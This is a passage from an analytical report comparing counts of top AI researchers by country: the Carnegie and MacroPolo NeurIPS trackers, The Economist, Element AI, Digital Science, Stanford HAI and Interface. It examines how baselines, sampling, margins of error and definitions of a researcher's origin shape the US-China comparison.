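With Carnegie's baseline, the share of top researchers working in the United States falls at a nearly constant pace, about 13 points in the first three years and 12 in the next three. With MacroPolo's published figure, it falls by 17 points and then by 8, so most of the decline happened before 2022. That was before the boom that followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released days before that year's conference ended.

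The American share is higher in Carnegie's version (46.4% rather than 42%) and the Chinese share is lower (27.1% rather than 28%). These differences are too large to be due to rounding. Dropping people whose workplace was unknown can't alone explain them either, because that would have raised both countries' shares in the same proportion.

A change in how the count treats company laboratories seems a more likely explanation. If MacroPolo counted researchers by where they worked to get 42%, and Carnegie counted them by where their employer was headquartered to get 46.4%, the United States would gain a lot, China would lose a little and the rest of the world would lose the most, which matches the figures. About 12% of the researchers outside the two countries would have to work for American companies, which is plausible.

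However, counting by headquarters would not change where anybody studied, and the shares for first degrees differ too. It also does not explain the share of Chinese graduates working in the United States. WRAL TechWire reported that 38% of the top researchers working in the United States in 2022 came from China. Since 42% of the sample worked in the United States, Chinese graduates there made up about 16% of the whole sample. Counting by headquarters should raise that figure, because it would add Chinese graduates at Microsoft in Beijing, but the figure in the Carnegie data is lower, at 14.7%.

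Ma and Yang probably recalculated the 2022 figures from a different set of records, such as a larger sample or only the people with complete histories. Their 57% retention rate for 2022 suggests that they went back to individual records, since Sheehan and Zhuang noted that the second tracker gave no figure for how many Chinese graduates stayed in China. MacroPolo had also restated an earlier result. Its first tracker reported that 53% of researchers worked outside the country of their first degree in 2019. Its second reported 42% for 2022 and a fall of 13 points, which implies 55% for 2019. No published account explains what Ma and Yang changed.

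The choice of baseline directly affects the Carnegie Endowment's finding that Chinese graduates' share of the researchers working in the United States rose by four points, to about 36%. Measured from the 38% that MacroPolo published, the share fell by two points.

### How uncertain the change since 2022 is

A change between two samples is less certain than either figure alone, because both samples contribute error. The two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. China's share has a margin of 1.6 points in 2022, if the sample was 3,150, and 0.7 points in 2025, so its rise is

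13.5 ± √(1.6² + 0.7²) = 13.5 ± 1.7 points.

Most of that margin comes from the 2022 sample. Even if Ma and Yang had traced every author in 2025, the margin would still be 1.6 points.

The 2022 margin could be considerably larger if MacroPolo's sample was the size of its first one and it again selected whole papers. Co-authors often work at the same university, so five people from one paper tell a researcher less about the world than five people from separate papers. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

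√[1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

where *m* is the number of authors per paper and *r* measures how alike co-authors are in where they work, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (always in the same country). With 4.66 authors per paper and an *r* of 0.5, which is a guess, the margin grows by a factor of about 1.7.

The table applies this to the gap between the two countries. The last column adds the American lead in 2022 to the Chinese lead of 6.4 points in 2025.

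| Assumption about the 2022 data | American lead in 2022 | Swing to China by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's shares, 3,150 people chosen separately | 19.3 ± 2.9 points | 25.7 ± 3.2 points |
| MacroPolo's shares, 675 people chosen separately | 14 ± 6.2 points | 20.4 ± 6.4 points |
| MacroPolo's shares, 675 people chosen by paper | 14 ± 10.5 points | 20.4 ± 10.5 points |

Even in the last row, the United States is ahead in 2022, and the swing towards China is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for China's lead in 2025 is weaker, because that lead may partly reflect which researchers had complete profiles. Even if the two countries were level in 2025, the United States would have lost a lead of 14 to 19 points in three years.

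Smaller changes are much less certain. The four-point rise in Chinese graduates' share of American researchers has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, even under the more favorable assumption of 3,150 people.

Ma and Yang list South Korea among the places that made notable gains, and mention its 77% retention rate in 2025. But on Odd Lots in 2024, Ma said that South Korea had kept 90% of its top researchers in the second tracker's data. Its graduates were only 2% of that sample. If the sample was 3,150 people, that is about 63 graduates, and South Korea probably did become worse at keeping its researchers. If the sample was 675, it is about 14 graduates, and two more of them taking jobs abroad would have been enough to lower the rate to its 2025 level.

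### Whether the method stayed the same

Ma and Yang write that they "held to the same methodology as previous editions", and describe the larger sample as the main difference. They did use the same conference and again assigned origin by first degree. Those choices matter most to the study's subject, and changing them would have made the figures for 2022 and 2025 hardly comparable.

Carnegie China replaced the earlier random sample with people whose histories were complete. This change in selection matters more than the addition of the two smaller tracks.

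Changing the selection method between editions can distort the trend more than using the same biased method throughout. If incomplete profiles had raised China's share by four points in both years, the errors would cancel and the reported rise would be correct. If they had raised it by four points only in 2025, the reported rise would be four points too large.

*The Economist*'s figures give some idea of how much this might matter. Besides its 51% for 2025, it found that 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 had started out in China, according to 凤凰网. MacroPolo's figure was also 29%.

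| First degree from China | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples (MacroPolo, then *The Economist*) | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Carnegie study | – | 46.3% | 57.4% |

The random samples show a rise of only four points after 2022, compared with 11 in the Carnegie study. *The Economist*'s figure is only a rough check. But if the true rise was closer to four points, most of the growth in Chinese-educated authors came before 2022, and China's growing share of graduates explains less of its rise as a place where researchers work than the Carnegie figures suggest.

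Ma and Yang could test this by applying their 2025 procedure to the researchers who wrote the 2022 papers, using the dates in the OpenReview histories to find where each person was in 2022. If China's share was close to 27%, the change in selection would hardly matter. If it was 31%, about four points of the reported rise would come from the change in method.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because the pandemic had disrupted travel and study for more than two years by 2022, and China did not fully reopen its borders until 2023. Ma told Odd Lots that he expected "a lot of distortions" in the data for those years and was reluctant to draw firm conclusions from them. Students who couldn't leave China would have raised its share in 2022, while researchers who couldn't return would have lowered it, so it is hard to say whether the baseline is too high or too low.

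### New samples and the same people

The Carnegie series is a repeated cross-section, because it draws a new sample of authors each time. Ma and Yang call it a "continuous longitudinal study", but social scientists usually reserve "longitudinal" for research that follows the same people over time.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Of the 87, 40 were professors, six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest worked for companies.

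With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 87% is roughly 79% to 92%. Spread evenly over six years, the departures come to a little over 2% a year. Sheehan and Zhuang compare the 87% with a historical stay rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate. The follow-up therefore shows no sign of a mass return, although the ten who went to China were accomplished. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

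This is consistent with a sharp fall in the American share, because the conference grew from about 5,000 people with accepted papers in 2019 to 25,677 in 2025. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which every 2019 author published again in 2025 and none had changed country. It applies the 2019 and 2025 work shares to all authors at each conference.

| Where they work | 2019 authors | Newcomers needed | 2025 authors |
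|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,950 | 5,830 | 8,780 |
| China | 550 | 9,880 | 10,430 |
| Elsewhere | 1,500 | 4,970 | 6,470 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,680 | 25,680 |

In this example, nobody leaves and the number of top researchers in the United States nearly triples, but the American share still falls from 59% to 34% because 48% of the newcomers work in China and only 28% in the United States. In reality, many of the 2019 authors did not publish at NeurIPS in 2025, so newcomers made up an even larger part of the conference.

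Adding the departures that Sheehan and Zhuang found makes almost no difference. Chinese graduates were 27% of the researchers at American institutions in 2019, or about 800 people in the example. If 10% of them went to China, China's total would rise by about 80, far less than the increase of nearly 10,000 needed to reach its 2025 level.

The follow-up can't show whether fewer Chinese students now come to the United States, since everyone in it was already there by 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang see some evidence that fewer are coming. A decline would have lasting effects, because researchers tend to work where they did their graduate studies. In the second tracker's data, according to MIT Technology Review, 80% of those who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who attended graduate school in China stayed in China. A student who starts a doctorate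 in Beijing because an American visa is hard to get will probably still be in China when the next edition appears, and will add to China's share without having moved there from the United States.

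## Other counts of AI researchers and why they differ

At least three other counts cover NeurIPS 2025. Companies and think tanks have also counted AI researchers using publication databases and professional networking sites. China leads in some of these counts and the United States in others, mostly because the counts include different people and define a researcher's origin differently.

### *The Economist*'s count of NeurIPS authors

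*The Economist*'s analysis is the closest to the Carnegie study because it also followed NeurIPS authors from their first degrees to their workplaces. City AM reports that 51% of authors had Chinese first degrees, and gives two more figures that the Carnegie study also measured.

| Measure | *The Economist* | Carnegie study |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 51% | 57.4% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | nearly 70% | 68.7% |
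| Top researchers working in China | about 37% | 40.6% |

City AM doesn't name a source for the 37%, but it fits the other two figures. If 51% of authors took their first degree in China and 70% of those stayed, the ones who stayed would make up 35.7% of all authors. At the rate in the Carnegie data, people educated elsewhere would add about 1.3 points, bringing the total to 37%.

The two counts therefore give similar figures for how many Chinese graduates stay but differ on how many authors are Chinese graduates, and that difference is enough to explain the gap in the last row. The similar retention figures are mildly reassuring about the Carnegie sample because they suggest that incomplete profiles did not hide a large group of Chinese graduates who had left.

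City AM adds that around three-fifths of Chinese graduates continued their studies in China. This helps separate people who never left from people who came back, which the Carnegie retention rate does not do. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 90% of those who attended graduate school in China stayed there to work. At that rate, people who did both degrees in China would account for about 54 points of the 70% retention rate. The other 16 points would be people who returned from graduate school abroad or never attended graduate school. So most of the Chinese graduates working in China would have stayed throughout, but nearly a quarter would not fit the phrase "staying put".

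*The Economist*'s figures for 2019 probably come from MacroPolo rather than a separate count. Both give 29% as the share of researchers with first degrees from China. City AM also reports that the share of Chinese graduates staying in China more than doubled from 2019, which is consistent with MacroPolo's 34% for that year.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 6.4-point difference in first degrees. *The Economist* sampled papers, and co-authors often studied in the same country, so the correction for clustering applies here too. Neither City AM nor 凤凰网 gives the sample size, so the table shows the margin of error for the difference between the two counts at three assumed sizes, each with about 6.7 authors per paper. The value *r* measures how similar co-authors are in where they took their first degrees.

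| Size of *The Economist*'s sample | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 papers, 4,000 authors | ±1.7 points | ±3.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 300 papers, 2,000 authors | ±2.3 points | ±4.4 points | ±5.7 points |
| 150 papers, 1,000 authors | ±3.2 points | ±6.1 points | ±8.0 points |

Only the margin in the last cell exceeds 6.4 points, and it is calculated for a small sample in which each paper's authors all studied in the same country. The margins would be somewhat wider if the number of authors per paper varied greatly, but with several hundred papers the difference would still be too large to be due to chance.

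The Carnegie study's reliance on complete histories is one possible cause of the difference. Another is that the study counts each person once, while a sample of papers overrepresents prolific authors, since someone with five papers is about five times as likely to appear in it as someone with one. Suppose 57.4% of authors took their first degree in China and averaged 1.3 papers each, while everyone else averaged 1.7. A sample of papers would then put the Chinese share at about 51%, even with no error in either count.

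If prolific authors explain the difference, the Carnegie figure is the better estimate of the number of people, and *The Economist*'s of the number of names on papers. If incomplete histories explain it, the Carnegie figure is too high. Counting how many papers each traced author had at the conference would help a lot to show which explanation is right, and Carnegie Endowment researchers Ma and Yang could do that with the records they have.

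### First authors and affiliations

The July 2026 chart that showed China as the main workplace of top AI researchers covered fewer people than readers tended to assume. Xi Chunying pointed out on 虎嗅网 that the chart's source label refers to the workplaces of first authors at NeurIPS, not those of all of a country's AI researchers.

Counting first authors gives every paper the same weight, however many people wrote it, and requires no career histories. But it leaves out the senior researchers who supervised the work, and it favors countries where students do much of the research, probably including China. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West.

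Praas and colleagues counted institutions instead of people for AI World, which KrASIA describes as affiliated with a European think tank. A companion analysis, *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025), compared all accepted papers from 2024 and 2025. It found that China had become the largest contributor to the conference and that its contribution was growing the fastest. The analysis lists Hong Kong separately from China among other research hubs. If its totals also separate them, adding Hong Kong would increase China's lead.

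An invented paper shows how much the choice of method can matter. It has six authors:

- The first author is a doctoral student at a university in Boston.
- The second and third work at a university in Shanghai.
- The fourth works at a company in Shanghai.
- The fifth is a professor at the same Shanghai university, with a second post at a university in Singapore.
- The sixth is a professor at the Boston university.

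| What is counted | China | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every author, with one workplace each | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Every institution on the paper, once | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every country on the paper, once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The United States leads by the first method, China leads by the second and third, and the fourth gives a three-way tie. In the second row, the professor with two posts is assumed to count under Shanghai. The last row follows the rule in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which counts an article once for each country on it, even if several authors are from the same country. That rule suits a chart of publications, but it gives a country with one author on a paper as much credit as a country with five.

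Many of these differences cancel out over a whole conference. China ranks first by first authors, by affiliations and in the Carnegie count of people. Missing degrees cannot have produced its lead in the first two counts. These two support the Carnegie ranking only indirectly, because they count papers or contributions to papers. If researchers in China write more NeurIPS papers per person than researchers in the United States, China could lead in papers even if both countries had the same number of authors.

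### Element AI and origin by doctorate

Element AI, a Canadian company, tried to count AI researchers worldwide before MacroPolo published its first tracker. For its 2019 Global AI Talent Report, it surveyed the authors at 21 leading AI conferences held in 2018 and searched online for people who described themselves as AI specialists. It found 22,400 authors and 36,524 self-described specialists, according to VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019).

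The two searches gave China very different positions. Python Programming Learning Circle's summary in *Where Are the World's AI Experts?* ranks China second as an employer of AI researchers, with just over 11%, behind the United States with 46%. Element AI's announcement lists the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany as the places where self-described specialists were concentrated, and does not mention China. The second search used LinkedIn, which BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* called predominantly Western when it covered an earlier edition of the report. China's absence therefore reflects where people keep LinkedIn profiles much more than where they do AI research.

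Element AI also measured researchers' movement from the country where they earned their doctorate, while the later MacroPolo trackers and the Carnegie study measure it from the country of their first degree. The table compares Element AI's results with MacroPolo's for NeurIPS 2019.

| | Element AI, conferences in 2018 | MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree that defines origin | Doctorate | First degree |
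| Origin in the United States | 44% | 20% |
| Origin in China | 11% | 29% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 59% |
| Working in China | over 11% | 11% |
| China's balance | Net gain | Net loss |

Element AI's origin figures cover only the authors with the most influential papers, so the two columns describe slightly different groups. Still, China's share of researchers by place of work is almost identical in both. Its share by origin is far lower when origin is measured by doctorate instead of first degree, which turns its net loss of researchers into a net gain.

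MacroPolo's method defines a researcher's origin by the country of the first degree, while Element AI's uses the country of the doctorate. If a Tsinghua graduate earns a doctorate at Stanford and takes a job in California, that person counts as a loss to China under the first definition and as an American who stayed at home under the second. If the same graduate returns to Beijing after the doctorate, they count as someone who never left under MacroPolo's method and as an arrival from the United States under Element AI's. The doctorate is better for measuring whether a country keeps the researchers it trains, and the first degree is better for identifying where they came from.

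The choice of starting point also changes the American position. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reported that the United States had an inflow of 21% and an outflow of 18% in Element AI's data, a small net gain. In the Carnegie data, 65% of the researchers working in the United States took their first degree in another country. Much of the American gain happens when students arrive for graduate school, before Element AI's measure begins.

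The report relied on LinkedIn, and it also acknowledged that it might miss work by private laboratories and independent researchers, according to TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. Its count of self-described specialists rose 66% in about a year, while its count of conference authors rose 19%. Some of the growth in specialists probably came from people adding AI to their profiles as the subject became fashionable.

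A year later, the report's team switched from conferences to papers posted on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before publication, to measure research. ContentEngine's *Element AI Founder Releases 2020 Global AI Talent Report* explains that a conference has limited seats and so does not fully capture the growth of the field. The objection partly applies to NeurIPS too, since a single conference can't show how quickly research is growing outside it.

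### Digital Science's active researchers

Digital Science, the company that runs the Dimensions publication database, puts the number of active AI researchers at 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That gives China a lead of 3.6 to one, compared with 1.2 to one among the authors the Carnegie study traced.

Digital Science's lower threshold for inclusion could explain much of this. It draws on a wide range of publications, so it includes researchers who have no paper at a highly selective conference. If China has many more people publishing AI research but a smaller proportion of them get papers into NeurIPS, its lead would be large in Digital Science's count and modest in a count based on NeurIPS.

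However, applying the Carnegie shares to all 25,677 authors implies about 10,400 NeurIPS authors in China and 8,800 in the United States, or 20% of China's active researchers and 63% of America's. The American percentage seems too high for one conference in one year. Digital Science probably uses "active" in a narrow sense that leaves out many NeurIPS authors, such as students with a first paper or company researchers who publish only occasionally. 凤凰网 doesn't define the term.

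The Chinese figure has also changed a lot. In July 2025, Ellis (2025) announced a Digital Science report in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. The report, which the company's chief executive, Daniel Hook, wrote using Dimensions data from 2000 to 2024, counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China. The later figure is 70% higher. AI research in China is growing quickly, but such a large, fast increase could also come from a change in who counts as active or which papers count as AI.

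Hook's analysis is more useful for comparing the volume of research. He found that in 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. Neither Ellis nor 凤凰网 reports where the researchers Digital Science counted were educated, so these figures cannot show whether China trained its researchers or attracted them.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the university's AI Index, uses a broader count that reverses the order. It puts more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, though it also finds that the United States is attracting new talent at the lowest rate in over a decade. Stanford counts inventors as well as authors, and its totals must be far larger than Digital Science's. It finds about 110 top AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in Switzerland, which has a population of about nine million.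 That is roughly 9,900 people, or 70% of Digital Science's figure for the entire United States.

### Interface and the wider AI workforce

The European think tank Interface counts people who work with AI, whether or not they publish. It uses data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public professional profiles and job postings. For Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), the researchers identified about 1.6 million people in the AI workforce and took a random sample of 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries. A language model then sorted the profiles into three groups:

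- people who know about AI but do not do technical work with it
- software and data professionals
- researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the family of methods behind most current AI systems

South Korea had the largest share of its AI workforce in the third group, at 27%, followed by Israel at 23% and Japan at 20%. These percentages do not show which country has the most researchers.

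The language model agreed with human classifications on 80 of 100 test profiles. Errors at that rate can make a small group look much larger. Suppose 10% of a country's AI workers belong in the third group, and the model misclassifies 20% of the profiles in each group, splitting them evenly between the other two. It would correctly place 8% of the workforce in the third group and wrongly add another 9%, for a total of 17%. In a country where the true share was 20%, the measured share would be 24%, so the errors would also shrink the gap between the two countries from 10 percentage points to 7.

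Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) extends the work to 84 countries and compares April 2024 with September 2025. The United States and India have the largest AI workforces in the study, which excludes mainland China because Revelio's data cover it poorly. Interface says this is a gap in the data, not a finding about China, and cites other research suggesting that Beijing and Shanghai each have more than 500,000 technology workers.

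Like the Carnegie study, Interface treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. It supports this choice with figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) showing that only 4% of undergraduates in the United States come from abroad, compared with 18% in Britain and as many as 28% in Australia and New Zealand. The American figure gives some support to the Carnegie study's origin shares, but it covers students of every subject, and future AI researchers may be more international than the average undergraduate.

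The two studies describe very different groups of people in the United States.

| First degree from | Share of the US AI workforce, September 2025 (Interface) | Share of top researchers in the United States, 2025 (Carnegie study) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 7.7% | about 36% |
| India | 19.0% | not in the main text |

Researchers with an Indian first degree are 4% of all the authors the Carnegie study traced, so they would make up less than 12% of its American total even if they all worked in the United States. Indian graduates are a large part of the American AI workforce but a much smaller part of American NeurIPS authors, while Chinese graduates are far more prominent at the conference than in the wider workforce.

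Interface also reports that the Chinese-educated share of the American AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in those 17 months, and it links falling shares in several countries to China's efforts to bring researchers home. The drop is probably too large for that to be the main explanation. If the workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-educated members would have had to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang found that only about 2% of leading Chinese researchers at American institutions left each year. Alternatively, the workforce could have grown by 38% while the number of Chinese-educated members stayed the same, but that would be remarkably fast growth.

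A change in the underlying profiles could account for part of the fall. Revelio's whole dataset covered 659 million people in the version Interface used for its 2025 study and 616 million in the later one. If Chinese graduates were overrepresented among the missing profiles, their share would have fallen even if nobody had moved. The data also cannot confirm that people returned to China, because anyone who did would usually disappear from the dataset.

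### What each count can answer

Estimates of the total number of AI researchers vary even more than the country rankings. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* compared Element AI's early estimate of about 22,000 researchers with doctorates to Tencent's estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 people, which included those who use AI in industry. The same kind of difference explains why Interface found more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany alone while Digital Science found 14,000 active researchers in the United States.

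| Count | Definition of origin | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie study | First degree | Where do NeurIPS authors from each country's universities now work? | Covers only authors with complete histories |
| *The Economist* | First degree | How much of the authorship at NeurIPS comes from people educated in China? | Favors authors with many papers |
| First-author chart | None | Where do the lead authors of NeurIPS papers work? | Omits all other authors |
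| AI World | None | Which institutions and regions contribute most to NeurIPS? | Does not count individual people |
| Element AI, 2019 | Doctorate | Where did conference authors work after their doctorates? | Describes 2018, and its wider search relied on LinkedIn |
| Digital Science | None reported | Which countries have the most people regularly publishing AI research? | Unclear meaning of "active" |
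| Stanford HAI | None reported | Which countries have the most AI authors and inventors for their population? | Combines research with patenting |
| Interface | First degree | Where did AI workers outside mainland China study, and how specialised are they? | Has almost no data on mainland China |
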